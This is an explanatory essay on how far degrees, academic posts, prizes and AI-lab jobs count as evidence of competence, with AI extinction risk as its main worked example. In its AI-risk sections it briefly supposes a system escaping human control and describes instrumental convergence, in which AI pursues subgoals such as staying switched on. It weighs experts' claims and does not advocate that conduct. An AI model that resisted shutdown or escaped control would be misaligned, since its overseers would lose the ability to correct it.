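# Credentials and Institutional Standing: Evidence of Competence or Prejudice?

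## What credentials are and why hearers use them

A credential is a publicly checkable mark of competence that an institution gives to a person, such as a degree, an academic post or a prize. People turn to credentials when they hear a technical claim they cannot fully check. A patient cannot repeat the trials behind a prescription, and a juror cannot redo a pathologist's examination, but either can find out in a minute where the speaker trained and now works. People have long disputed how much this information should count.

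A recent example shows how quickly hearers turn to credentials. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote on social media that people at both companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hardly any of his readers could test this, since the evidence lay in private conversations and unreleased models, but they could see where he had worked. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) introduces him by his two employers before giving his name. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), published on September 10, identifies the source of such a warning in its headline only by employer.

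### Four kinds of standing

Coxon's former jobs gave him institutional standing, the credibility a person draws from a current or former position in an institution. They are not credentials in the strict sense, because no institution issued them as a mark of competence. Disputes over technical claims usually involve four kinds of standing: a degree, an academic post, a prize or general eminence, and a job at an AI lab. These differ in what someone checked about the person beforehand.

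For a bachelor's degree, teachers grade a student over several years on problems whose answers they mostly know already. For a doctorate, a handful of examiners read one thesis and judge whether it adds anything to its subject. The university does not repeat the assessment later, so a doctorate from 1985 records what a few examiners thought that year.

A university appoints a professor by comparing candidates. A committee reads their publications, hears them lecture and asks outside specialists for letters. If the university offers tenure (a permanent appointment), it repeats much of this review some years later. The committee judges research on questions whose answers nobody knew in advance, which comes closer to testing the ability a hearer usually cares about. But who gets the post also depends on how many posts the department had that year and which subfields it wanted to fill.

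Prize committees judge past work, often decades old, that other people have had time to test. The 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, went to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind current AI. Hinton has since also won the Nobel Prize in Physics. When a researcher is eminent without a prize, for instance because their work is heavily cited, no single body has assessed them, and a hearer has to guess who checked what.

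A lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable AI models. It uses interviews, technical tests and references to judge whether a candidate can do the work. Outsiders can confirm that someone held the job, but they rarely see how well the person did in the hiring process. Unlike the other three kinds of standing, the job also gives access to the newest models. After Coxon resigned, Bengio argued that scientists at the leading labs have a distinctive view of these models and often notice risks months before the public can use those models, as 董 reports in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"). That is a reason to listen to lab scientists even if the hiring tests were poor.

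The institution did not examine the speaker's current claim in any of these four cases, so the hearer has to infer from the earlier check whether the claim is credible.

### Testimony and credibility

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any case in which one person tells another that something is so, in or out of court. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most of them regard it as an important source of knowledge and perhaps the only way to know as much as people ordinarily think they know. They disagree about what a hearer needs before believing a speaker. Reductionists, in a tradition going back to David Hume, hold that she needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that she may believe what she hears unless she has an unanswered reason for doubt. The Stanford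 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the disagreement with an example in which two people tell you that your team won last night. You are clearly justified in believing a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter, but it is much less clear whether you are justified in believing a stranger.

A credential gives hearers some of the evidence about a stranger that they would already have about a friend. A strict reductionist could object that it gives them little, since a diploma is itself the university's testimony about its graduate, and most hearers know about it only because someone told them. The objection has some force, but hearers also have their own experience of credentialed people's work. They have driven over bridges that licensed engineers designed and recovered under treatments that qualified doctors chose. For a non-reductionist,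 credentials matter little as long as nobody objects to what the speaker said. They begin to matter when two speakers contradict each other, because each one's word is then a reason to doubt the other's.

Some philosophers argue from results in social psychology that people are bad at telling when a particular statement is false, though others read the evidence differently. If people are bad at this, hearers have more reason to rely on a check on the speaker that somebody else made earlier.

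In conversation, a hearer has to judge a speaker's competence and sincerity quickly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that hearers do this by relying on generalizations about social types, such as the family doctor. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, calls these generalizations stereotypes. In her sense of the word, relying on a stereotype may be proper or misleading, depending on the stereotype. "People with doctorates in virology know a lot about viruses" is a good stereotype. It helps a hearer judge competence but hardly helps with sincerity, since someone with a doctorate can still lie.

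A speaker suffers a credibility deficit when a hearer gives her less belief than the evidence about her and her claim supports, and has a credibility excess when the hearer gives her more. In one of Fricker's examples, patients ask an overworked general practitioner questions that call for a specialist's training. They assume he knows the answers. He is the only doctor they can reach, and correcting their assumption would damage the confidence the relationship needs. His medical degree is real and he is honest, yet he has a credibility excess on those questions.

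In the other example, a philosopher looks up a new acquaintance on the web and finds his name under medical sciences. When he criticizes a theory in her own field, ethics, she discounts what he says. He is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department. The listing, though good evidence of where he worked, was poor evidence of what he knew, and it put him in credibility deficit for the whole conversation. Fricker calls this an innocent error. She would not call it an injustice even if the search had been careless, because she reserves that word for misjudgments with something ethically bad in them. In her account, that means prejudice, which is roughly a judgment, resistant to counter-evidence, about a kind of person.

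### The matching rule

Fricker regards it as obvious that a hearer must match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is offering the truth. This aim is hard to dispute, but it gives a hearer little help in deciding how much credibility a doctorate warrants.

One gap in the rule is that it does not determine how much a credential should change a hearer's confidence. Suppose a hearer thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then learns that the speaker has a doctorate in the field. If she knows nothing else, her confidence should end up near 60 percent if people with that doctorate are right about such claims six times in ten, and near 95 percent if they are right nineteen times in twenty. The difference comes entirely from their success rate, which is not part of the rule. Fricker concedes this in a note, where she doubts that any precise "credibility ratio"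 fixes how much belief a hearer may have.

The other gap concerns what "the evidence" includes. Some of it is about the speaker, such as training, past record and motives, and some is about the claim, such as the argument, the data and what other people found when they looked. Fricker's rule requires hearers to match their judgment to the total evidence, but it doesn't specify how much the speaker's training should still count when there is plenty of evidence about the claim. Two people can both accept the rule even if one thinks a sound proof makes the prover's degree irrelevant and the other thinks the degree always adds a little.

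The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* that the rule is too weak. Her most striking case is about experts. For years American prosecutors won convictions for "shaken baby syndrome" on medical testimony alone. Doctors testified that bleeding under the brain's outer membrane, bleeding in the retina and brain swelling, when found together, could only be caused by violent shaking, and that the culprit was whoever had last been with the baby while it was conscious. In 1996 a jury convicted Audrey Edmunds of reckless homicide on such testimony, and she received eighteen years in prison. Nobody had seen her shake the child, and there were no other apparent signs of trauma. From 2001 researchers showed that infections and illnesses such as sickle-cell anemia can produce the same three symptoms, and that a baby may lose consciousness hours or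 days after an injury.

Lackey attributes the verdicts in such trials to credibility excess. She argues that no number of character witnesses and no blameless record of caring for children could outweigh one expert, and that the same testimony from an equally reliable person without the title would probably have led to a different verdict. This seems too hard on the jury of 1996. Jurors cannot observe reliability directly, so they look at titles, and the doctors were reporting what much of their profession then believed. The jurors may have followed Fricker's rule fairly well, given the evidence in the courtroom, and still convicted on bad science. Lackey also holds that people are responsible for evidence they should have had, as well as for the evidence they do have. That criticism fits the prosecutors and courts that carried on after 2001 much better than the jurors.

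She also argues that hearers can judge one speaker correctly and still wrong her by overrating everyone else. Her example is a research team whose men judge a female colleague accurately but overrate one another. Similarly, if a hearer judges a self-taught researcher accurately but overrates the professors around her, the researcher loses every disagreement with them, just as she would if the hearer had underrated her. Fricker's rule forbids this, provided that the hearer applies it to the professors too.

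### The dispute over AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. People who take it seriously argue that companies may build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to reliably give them goals that match what humans want, and that people could then permanently lose control of them. Some early advocates of this view, including the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had no degree, which gave hearers who judged speakers by credentials an easy reason to pass over them. Credentials no longer give such hearers a clear answer, because the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning disagree. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply concerned, and Bengio worries that society is not ready for what is coming, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. LeCun told Forlini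 that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he blames recent incidents with AI agents on bad engineering. Anyone who counts the award in favor of Hinton and Bengio has to count it for LeCun as well. All three can deserve a hearing, since a credible person may be wrong on a given occasion, but hearers cannot tell from the award which of them is wrong about AI risk.

Even one laureate does not always offer a single opinion to defer to. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, as 董 reports. Six weeks later Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1 percent. A third figure, 10 to 20 percent, was for societal collapse, a different outcome. Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild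 guess". In an interview that Scribner (2026) describes in *Enough predictions*, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said of Hinton's estimate, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific."

Huang is telling hearers to disregard the speaker's title, while Bengio, in defending the lab scientists, is telling them to give weight to the speaker's position. How far to follow either advice depends on what a credential shows about whether its holder is right on the matter at hand, how much it still adds once someone has examined the work itself, and when relying on credentials is a fault in the hearer.

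## Credentials as evidence of competence

A surgeon's license is some evidence that she is competent, for three reasons. The exams and the long apprenticeship stop many people who would have made bad surgeons from getting a license. Years of supervised operating make those who do get one better at surgery. And a licensing board can take the license away, so the surgeon has something to lose if she is careless or lies.

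These reasons have different implications for a self-taught person who lacks the credential but has enough talent to have earned it. If the credential works only by selection, he is as competent as the people who hold it, but the hearer can't tell him from those who would have failed. If it works by training, he is probably less competent, unless he learned the same things elsewhere, as a programmer can at home but a surgeon can't. If it works by accountability, the lack of it is no evidence about his ability, though he may have less to lose by being wrong.

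Surgeons clearly need to be selected as well as trained. The philosophers Parr and Theofilopoulou, in *Against Credentialism*, suspect that no amount of training would make either of them a competent surgeon. They think few jobs are like this, and that in most, an employer who passes over the best-qualified applicant mainly has to spend more on training.

A doctorate does little to hold its holder accountable, because universities hardly ever revoke one over a false statement. A working professor does have a reputation to protect, but colleagues can only punish mistakes they recognize. The doctors who testified about shaken baby syndrome in the 1990s, for example, risked little by repeating what much of their profession believed. Accountability gives a hearer some assurance that the speaker is sincere and careful, but it makes the speaker more likely to be right only if the people holding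 her to account know the truth.

### Spence's signaling model

A credential can sort people even if nobody fails the exam and nobody learns anything, because people decide for themselves whether to pursue it. Michael Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when this happens. In his model, an employer can see how much education applicants have before hiring them, but not how productive they are. Half of them, say, would produce goods worth 1 and the other half goods worth 2. Education doesn't change their productivity. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

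Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is productive and that anyone with less is not. He therefore pays 2 to the first group and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who got the 1.5 units would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he gets without any education, so he doesn't get it. A more productive applicant would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she does. The employer then finds that his belief was correct. The same happens with any requirement between 1 and 2 units. Below 1, the less productive applicants would also get the education, and above 2 nobody would.

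The result depends on education being harder for less competent applicants. If a unit of education were equally hard for everyone, both kinds of applicant would make the same choice and the employer could learn nothing from it. A doctorate plausibly meets this condition to some extent, since years of research are more miserable for people who are bad at it. Tuition fees don't meet it, because they are hardest on people with little money, whatever their ability.

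Education may fail to distinguish productive applicants even when it costs them less than it costs others. Spence considers a case where education comes only in amounts of one unit or three. Three units cost the productive applicants more than they gain, and one unit costs too little to distinguish them from the others. A doctorate is also a large, all-or-nothing amount of education. A good researcher who can already get interesting work may reasonably decide that five or six years is too long to spend on one, and then her lack of a doctorate is poor evidence about her ability.

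Spence also concludes from the model that a job can have a stable prerequisite that conveys no information. Suppose the employer is sure that applicants with less than 0.4 units of education are the less productive kind, and thinks those with at least 0.4 are equally likely to be either kind. He pays 1.5 to applicants who meet the requirement and 1 to those who don't. Even the less productive applicants gain by meeting it, since they keep 1.1 after the cost of doing so. Everyone therefore meets the requirement, and the employer never sees evidence against his belief about those who don't.

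### Likelihood ratios

Most real credentials fall between Spence's perfect signal and his empty one. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a credential, it is the share of competent people who hold it divided by the share of incompetent people who do. Lacking the credential has its own ratio, which is the share of competent people without it divided by the share of incompetent people without it.

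To use a ratio, the hearer converts her starting probability to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. The table applies this method to three credentials. All its percentages are invented, and the last two columns assume she initially gives the speaker a 25 percent chance of being competent, or odds of 1 to 3.

| Credential | Competent people who hold it | Incompetent people who hold it | Ratio for having it | Ratio for lacking it | Chance of competence with it | Chance without it |
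|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's license | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 | 97% | 2% |
| PhD in a young research field | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 | 62% | 16% |
| Bachelor's degree in engineering | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.05 | 35% | 2% |

A field of 1,000 people illustrates the PhD row. Of these, 250 are competent, and 125 of the competent people have a PhD, as do 75 of the 750 incompetent ones. That makes 200 people with PhDs, of whom 125 are competent, and 800 without, of whom 125 are also competent. Learning that a speaker has a PhD raises the hearer's estimate that he is competent from 25 to about 62 percent, while learning that he has none lowers it only to 16 percent. The drop is small because most people in the field, including half of the competent ones, have no PhD. A hearer who ignored everyone without one would miss half of the competent people.

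Having the engineering degree, by contrast, is weak evidence of competence, since so many incompetent engineers have it too, but lacking it counts against a speaker about as heavily as lacking a license counts against a surgeon. So to judge how much the absence of a credential matters, a hearer needs to know how many competent people lack it, and can't rely on how impressive it is.

Competent people can also be wrong, so a credential is weaker evidence that a particular claim is true than that the speaker is competent. Suppose competent researchers in the young field are right about claims of some kind eight times in ten, and incompetent ones five times in ten. Then a claim from a speaker with a PhD has about a 69 percent chance of being true, and one from a speaker without a PhD about 55 percent. The two speakers differ by 47 percentage points in their chance of being competent, but their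 claims differ by only 14 points in their chance of being true. On a question so hard that competent people do no better than the rest, the difference between the claims would vanish.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

A hearer usually has more than a credential to go on. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, and he lists five kinds of evidence the novice might have: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, third parties' opinions of how expert the two are, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He treats credentials as a special case of third-party opinion, because a degree or an accreditation records that other experts once judged its holder competent.

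A novice will find it hard to use the two experts' arguments, since they rest largely on statements that only a specialist can check. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is warier of quick and smooth replies, which a good debater or a well-coached witness can produce without knowing more.

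Agreement among several experts is stronger evidence than one expert's opinion only if the experts are at least partly independent of each other. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice knows the guru's opinion, she can predict each follower's, whether or not the guru is right, so a follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and adds no evidence. A follower who copies the guru only 40 percent of the time also adds nothing if he is just as likely to copy him when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

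The same calculation applies to a person's list of credentials. If a university appoints a researcher mainly because she has a doctorate from a famous department, and a prize committee later chooses her mainly because of the appointment, her three credentials together are only slightly stronger evidence of competence than the doctorate alone. A hearer who multiplied three separate ratios would be far too confident in her competence.

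Interests are often easier to discover than expertise. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers in both groups presumably had similar degrees, so a reader could not have predicted the difference from their credentials.

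According to Goldman, certifiers check whether a trainee has mastered the methods they consider fundamental to the field, and whether he knows or believes what they consider its fundamental facts. A credential is therefore partly a record of agreement with the people who granted it, and if they are wrong about something basic, the people they certify will tend to be wrong about it too. Goldman thinks Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession casts serious doubt on the real expertise of its members, although credentials are common in the field.

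He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and they can also support credentials. If some experts have repeatedly been right in ways that outsiders could verify, the people they train will plausibly have similar knowledge and methods. Some experts teach better than others or set stricter standards for their trainees, so information about the program also matters. Credentials are therefore respectable evidence, but secondary to track records. In a field whose leading figures have never had to make predictions that outsiders could check, a doctorate mainly shows that the holder satisfied those figures.

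### What personnel research has found

Psychologists usually report how well education level predicts job performance as a correlation, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if one predicts the other perfectly. The blog post *Does education level matter?* (2009) compares two summaries of the research. Schmidt and Hunter, in a well-known 1998 review, put the correlation at .10. Ng and Feldman, who later combined nearly 300 studies, found .09 when supervisors rated performance, .24 for objective measures of it, and .25 for ratings of creativity. They concluded that education level was a good screening device, while the blogger concluded from the same numbers that there were better ways to find the right person.

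The alternatives include job-knowledge tests and work samples, in which applicants do part of the job. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined the evidence for these and many other methods. A correlation comes out too low if the people studied are more alike than the people who applied for the job. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had often corrected for this far too much, because they took the size of the correction from studies of applicants and applied it to studies of current employees, where it should usually have been small. The estimated validity of work samples fell from .54 to .33, and that of job-knowledge tests from .48 to .40.

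Sackett and colleagues did not have enough information to re-estimate the figure for education, so they left it out of their ranking. The table shows the old figure beside their new ones, and a correlation for academic performance from *Making the grade?* (2024). The last column converts the correlations into head counts, assuming that both the measure and performance follow a bell curve.

| Measure | Correlation with job performance | Of 100 people in the top half on the measure, number in the top half for performance |
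|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 | 64 |
| Job-knowledge test | .40 | 63 |
| Work sample | .33 | 61 |
| Academic performance | .21 | 57 |
| Education level (1998 figure) | .10 | 53 |
| Earlier work experience | .07 | 52 |

With no information, the number in the last column would be 50. Being in the top half for education has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, and being in the top half on a job-knowledge test has one of about 1.7. Neither would change a hearer's mind by much. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that the methods at the top of their list are specific to individual jobs, and that such methods tend to do better than tests of general traits such as intelligence or personality.

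The figure for job-knowledge tests has since come down a little. Van Iddekinge, Krivacek and colleagues (2025), in *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?*, combined 87 samples and found a correlation with job performance of .30 for all such tests and .36 for tests specific to a job. The correlation was .47 for tests that employers used to select or promote people, but only .21 for tests that professions such as law and medicine use to certify their members, which is no better than for academic performance in general. The .21 probably understates how well a license predicts performance, because people who fail a certification test mostly don't go on to practice, so researchers can't observe how badly they would have done.

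A similar problem affects the figure for education. Many employers consider only graduates, so their employees differ less in education than the population does. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if an employer hires the top half of applicants based only on one measure, the spread of that measure among the people hired is 60 percent of the spread among all applicants. Correcting for a reduction of that size would raise a correlation of .10 to only about .17, which is still well below the correlation for work samples.

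These studies cover jobs of all kinds, not research in particular, and most of them measure success by a supervisor's opinion rather than by whether the employee's claims turned out to be true. They also treat education as a single scale, so a doctorate in history counts the same as one in computer science. The blogger notes that the type of degree may matter and that Ng and Feldman did not analyze it. A doctorate in the relevant field is more like a work sample than like a few extra years of school, because the candidate must produce research and specialists judge it. Education's higher correlation with creativity is also some reason to expect it to predict performance better in research than in routine work. The .10 correlation therefore probably understates how well a doctorate indicates research ability, but nothing in these studies supports a ratio close to the surgeon's 95. They do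 suggest that a hearer who can look at a sample of someone's work should prefer it to a count of their years in education.

### When a credential is strong evidence

Having a credential is strong evidence of competence only if incompetent people rarely get it, and lacking one is strong evidence of incompetence only if competent people rarely go without it. Surgery plausibly meets both conditions. Examiners can watch candidates operate, patients recover or die soon enough for the profession to learn which methods work, and talented surgeons need the license to practice legally. A young research field may meet neither condition. Its founders necessarily trained in something else, able people can start work without a degree in it, and examiners may have to grade answers that nobody can yet check, such as predictions about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.

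One objection to this arithmetic is that hearers almost never know the rates. Nobody publishes the share of incompetent researchers who have PhDs, and people would disagree about whom to count as incompetent. The result is sensitive to that share. If it is 5 percent instead of 10, a PhD in the young field raises the chance of competence from 25 to 77 percent, but if it is 30 percent, the chance rises only to 36 percent. The estimate for the surgeon's license is more robust. Even if five times as many quacks held a license as the table assumes, a license would still bring the chance of competence to 86 percent.

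*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, expresses doubt that novices who face conflicting experts can reliably reach a better justified judgment by assessing the experts' reliability. It grants that judging the issue for themselves is extremely unpromising too. This is a serious worry when both experts have good credentials, because the ratios largely cancel and the novice must rely on fine differences that she is badly placed to judge. It is less serious when she compares a licensed surgeon with an unlicensed one, since a rough guess at the rates is enough.

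Not knowing the rates is a reason to give a credential less weight, but not to ignore it. A hearer who thinks 5 percent and 30 percent are equally likely rates for the PhD can use the average, 17.5 percent. The ratio is then about 2.9, and her estimate rises from 25 to 49 percent. But she can't correct a bad guess without hearing from people both with and without PhDs. Similarly, Spence noticed that if employers' beliefs keep some group out of the market, the employers never get the experience that would change those beliefs. A hearer who listens only to people with PhDs may learn a good deal about how often they are right, but she will never find out how many competent people don't have a PhD.

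## Whether a credential covers the question asked

A surgeon's license is strong evidence that she can operate and almost no evidence that she can forecast an election. Few people would confuse those two abilities, but fame in one subject easily lends credibility in another. The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold, and vitamin manufacturers paid for his efforts to promote them. When researchers tested these claims and found no such benefits, he accused the medical establishment of fraud.

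### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who judges questions in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne counts someone as an expert in a field only if she has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. This definition doesn't include degrees or posts, so a self-taught person with the evidence and skills is not trespassing. A professor may trespass even within her own department, because a field in Ballantyne's sense can be very narrow.

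Much trespassing is harder to spot than Pauling's, because many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, for instance, researchers need paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who confidently names the cause without knowing the other fields is trespassing, even though the question is partly about geology.

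Suppose she then realizes that climatologists have relevant evidence she has never looked at. She has learned that she reached her opinion in an unreliable way, though nothing new about the extinction itself, and Ballantyne argues that this is a reason to hold the opinion less confidently. A mechanic who knows two reliable tests for an engine fault may run only the quick one, since it is good enough alone. The geologist can't skip climatology in the same way if her question needs both fields. She can learn climatology, or she can limit herself to questions that geology can answer, including conditional ones such as what follows if the climatologists are right. She can also investigate the wider question, since Ballantyne objects only to her holding a confident answer to it.

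A trespasser might reply that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as Ballantyne believes of astrology, or that her own field's evidence already settles the matter. He thinks she can rarely know that another field is irrelevant without studying it, and that people would hardly still be arguing if her field's evidence settled the matter. A more tempting reply is that her skills carry over. The experiments he cites suggest that skills carry over best to similar tasks. In one, historians read conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but the other historians still did better than high school students. In another, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number.

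Ballantyne asks how confident an expert should be in her own opinion on a question outside her field, while a hearer wants to know whom to believe. An overconfident expert may still be the best person to believe. For example, a historian of France may be too sure of her view of the Battle of Lexington and still be a better guide to it than a room full of teenagers.

Other writers are more tolerant of trespassing. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. But they add that a trespasser must also judge well whom to defer to, which means taking specialists' opinions and debates very seriously. Mikkel Gerken, whose work Satta (2022) discusses in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, proposes that experts should qualify what they say outside their field if hearers may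 take it for expert testimony. Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* (Noahpinion), objects that Ballantyne never explains who decides which field belongs to whom and neglects the benefits of trespassing.

Smith's objection is strongest when no profession has an established claim to a question, as with AI risk. Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests they test their answers on colleagues from the other fields. He admits that a trespasser may struggle to tell whether a colleague is representative of her field, which is Goldman's novice problem.

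### The parts of the AI risk claim

Anyone who estimates how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe has to answer questions from several fields. The table divides the claim into five parts.

| Part of the claim | Question | Whose training bears on it | How soon they find out they were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trends | How soon could AI do what a catastrophe would require? | Machine learning researchers, and people who measure AI progress | Months to years |
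| How training shapes goals | Will training produce systems with goals their developers didn't intend? | Machine learning researchers, especially those who study this problem | Days or weeks for current models, unknown for much more capable ones |
| Security | Could a system escape control, or do great harm through computer networks, pathogens or weapons? | Security engineers, virologists, nuclear weapons specialists | Quickly for break-ins, perhaps never for the worst cases |
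| Institutional behavior | Would companies and governments notice the danger and stop in time? | Political scientists, economists, historians, experienced regulators | Years, with few comparable cases |
| Long-range forecasting | How likely is all this over several decades? | Forecasters with scored records, mostly on short-range questions | Decades |

A Turing Award for deep learning is relevant to the questions about capabilities and goals, but only loosely, because inventing a way to train networks is different from predicting what goals a far more capable network will have. The award has almost no bearing on whether a regulator would act in time. No credential covers the whole claim. Full-time AI safety research probably comes closest, because it requires reading about most of these questions. But people who already worry about AI risk are more likely to choose that work, so the researchers'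 agreement is weaker evidence than if they had entered the field with mixed opinions.

Knowing one part of a question well may hardly narrow the overall estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of an AI catastrophe into four components. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to happen, and a researcher knows that the first has a 90 percent chance. If she can only place the chance of each of the others between 10 and 90 percent, assuming the earlier ones have happened, then the chance of all four is anywhere from 0.09 to 66 percent.

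Published estimates differ even more widely. The same paper lists LeCun at 0 percent, Hinton and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at about 50 percent, and Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100 percent. Its figure for Hinton is far above the ones he gave in 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that such estimates can't draw on historical data and that there is no standard method for producing them.

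### How much AI researchers know about AI safety

People who want an expert on AI risk often look for a machine learning researcher. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked such researchers how well they knew the ideas behind warnings about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

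One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Many arguments for AI risk depend on it. Of the respondents, 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract says that only 21 percent "had heard of" it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) For scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 58 percent were equally unfamiliar, and for the alignment problem itself, 33 percent were. The respondents also had gaps in their own subject, since 41 percent were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard kind of statistical model.

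Respondents who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, though people who are already worried also have more reason to read it. The safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship program that funded the survey, probably also account for part of the pattern. The pattern is fairly weak, too. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −.23, so one explains only about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

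Field also ran an experiment relevant to his explanation, in which he randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. None of the texts clearly changed people's opinions, but five minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got past this stage.

Knowing an argument doesn't show that it is sound. Ballantyne grants that astrologers know things about astrology that he doesn't, and he still dismisses their claims. But the survey shows that a hearer can't assume a published machine learning researcher has considered the main arguments about AI risk. This applies equally to the 77 percent who agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and the 43 percent who thought such risks overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must have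 held both views.

### When experience makes judgment reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to expert intuition from opposing traditions, Kahneman's documenting people's biases and Klein's studying how skilled professionals make good decisions at work. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* adds that such learning takes a lot of experience and timely, reliable feedback. Medicine and firefighting meet these conditions fairly well.

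An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Collins's *Expertise* contrasts poker with the stock market. A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds stay the same and she can learn them. A stock picker can learn little from public information, because prices probably reflect it already.

Much everyday machine learning research meets both conditions. A researcher who changes how she trains a model can see within days whether it improved. Forecasting AI progress a year or two ahead meets them only partly, because the answers arrive but the pace of progress may have changed by then. Forecasting an AI catastrophe meets neither, because nobody has seen one and the feedback would come too late to learn from. An experienced researcher's gut feeling about extinction therefore deserves little extra weight, even if it is strong, since Kahneman and Klein warn that feeling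 sure is not a reliable sign of being right.

Their conditions apply to intuition, however, not to explicit reasoning. An engineer can calculate that a new kind of bridge would collapse without having watched one fall. Similarly, a researcher's argument for a warning may be good even though she has had no feedback, but then a hearer has to examine the argument.

### Experts against skilled forecasters

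In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*. Tetlock and his collaborators later scored people's predictions in a geopolitical forecasting tournament and named the most accurate two percent superforecasters, a standing based on accuracy rather than a degree.

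In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity, including AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the institute's scores for the first 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

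The experts may not have known more about AI than the superforecasters did. Perhaps they are just more hopeful about technology, and AI happened to advance quickly. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in green technology, and there they were more wrong. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

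The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. Participants' accuracy also had no clear relation to their beliefs about long-term risk, so people can't yet use these scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

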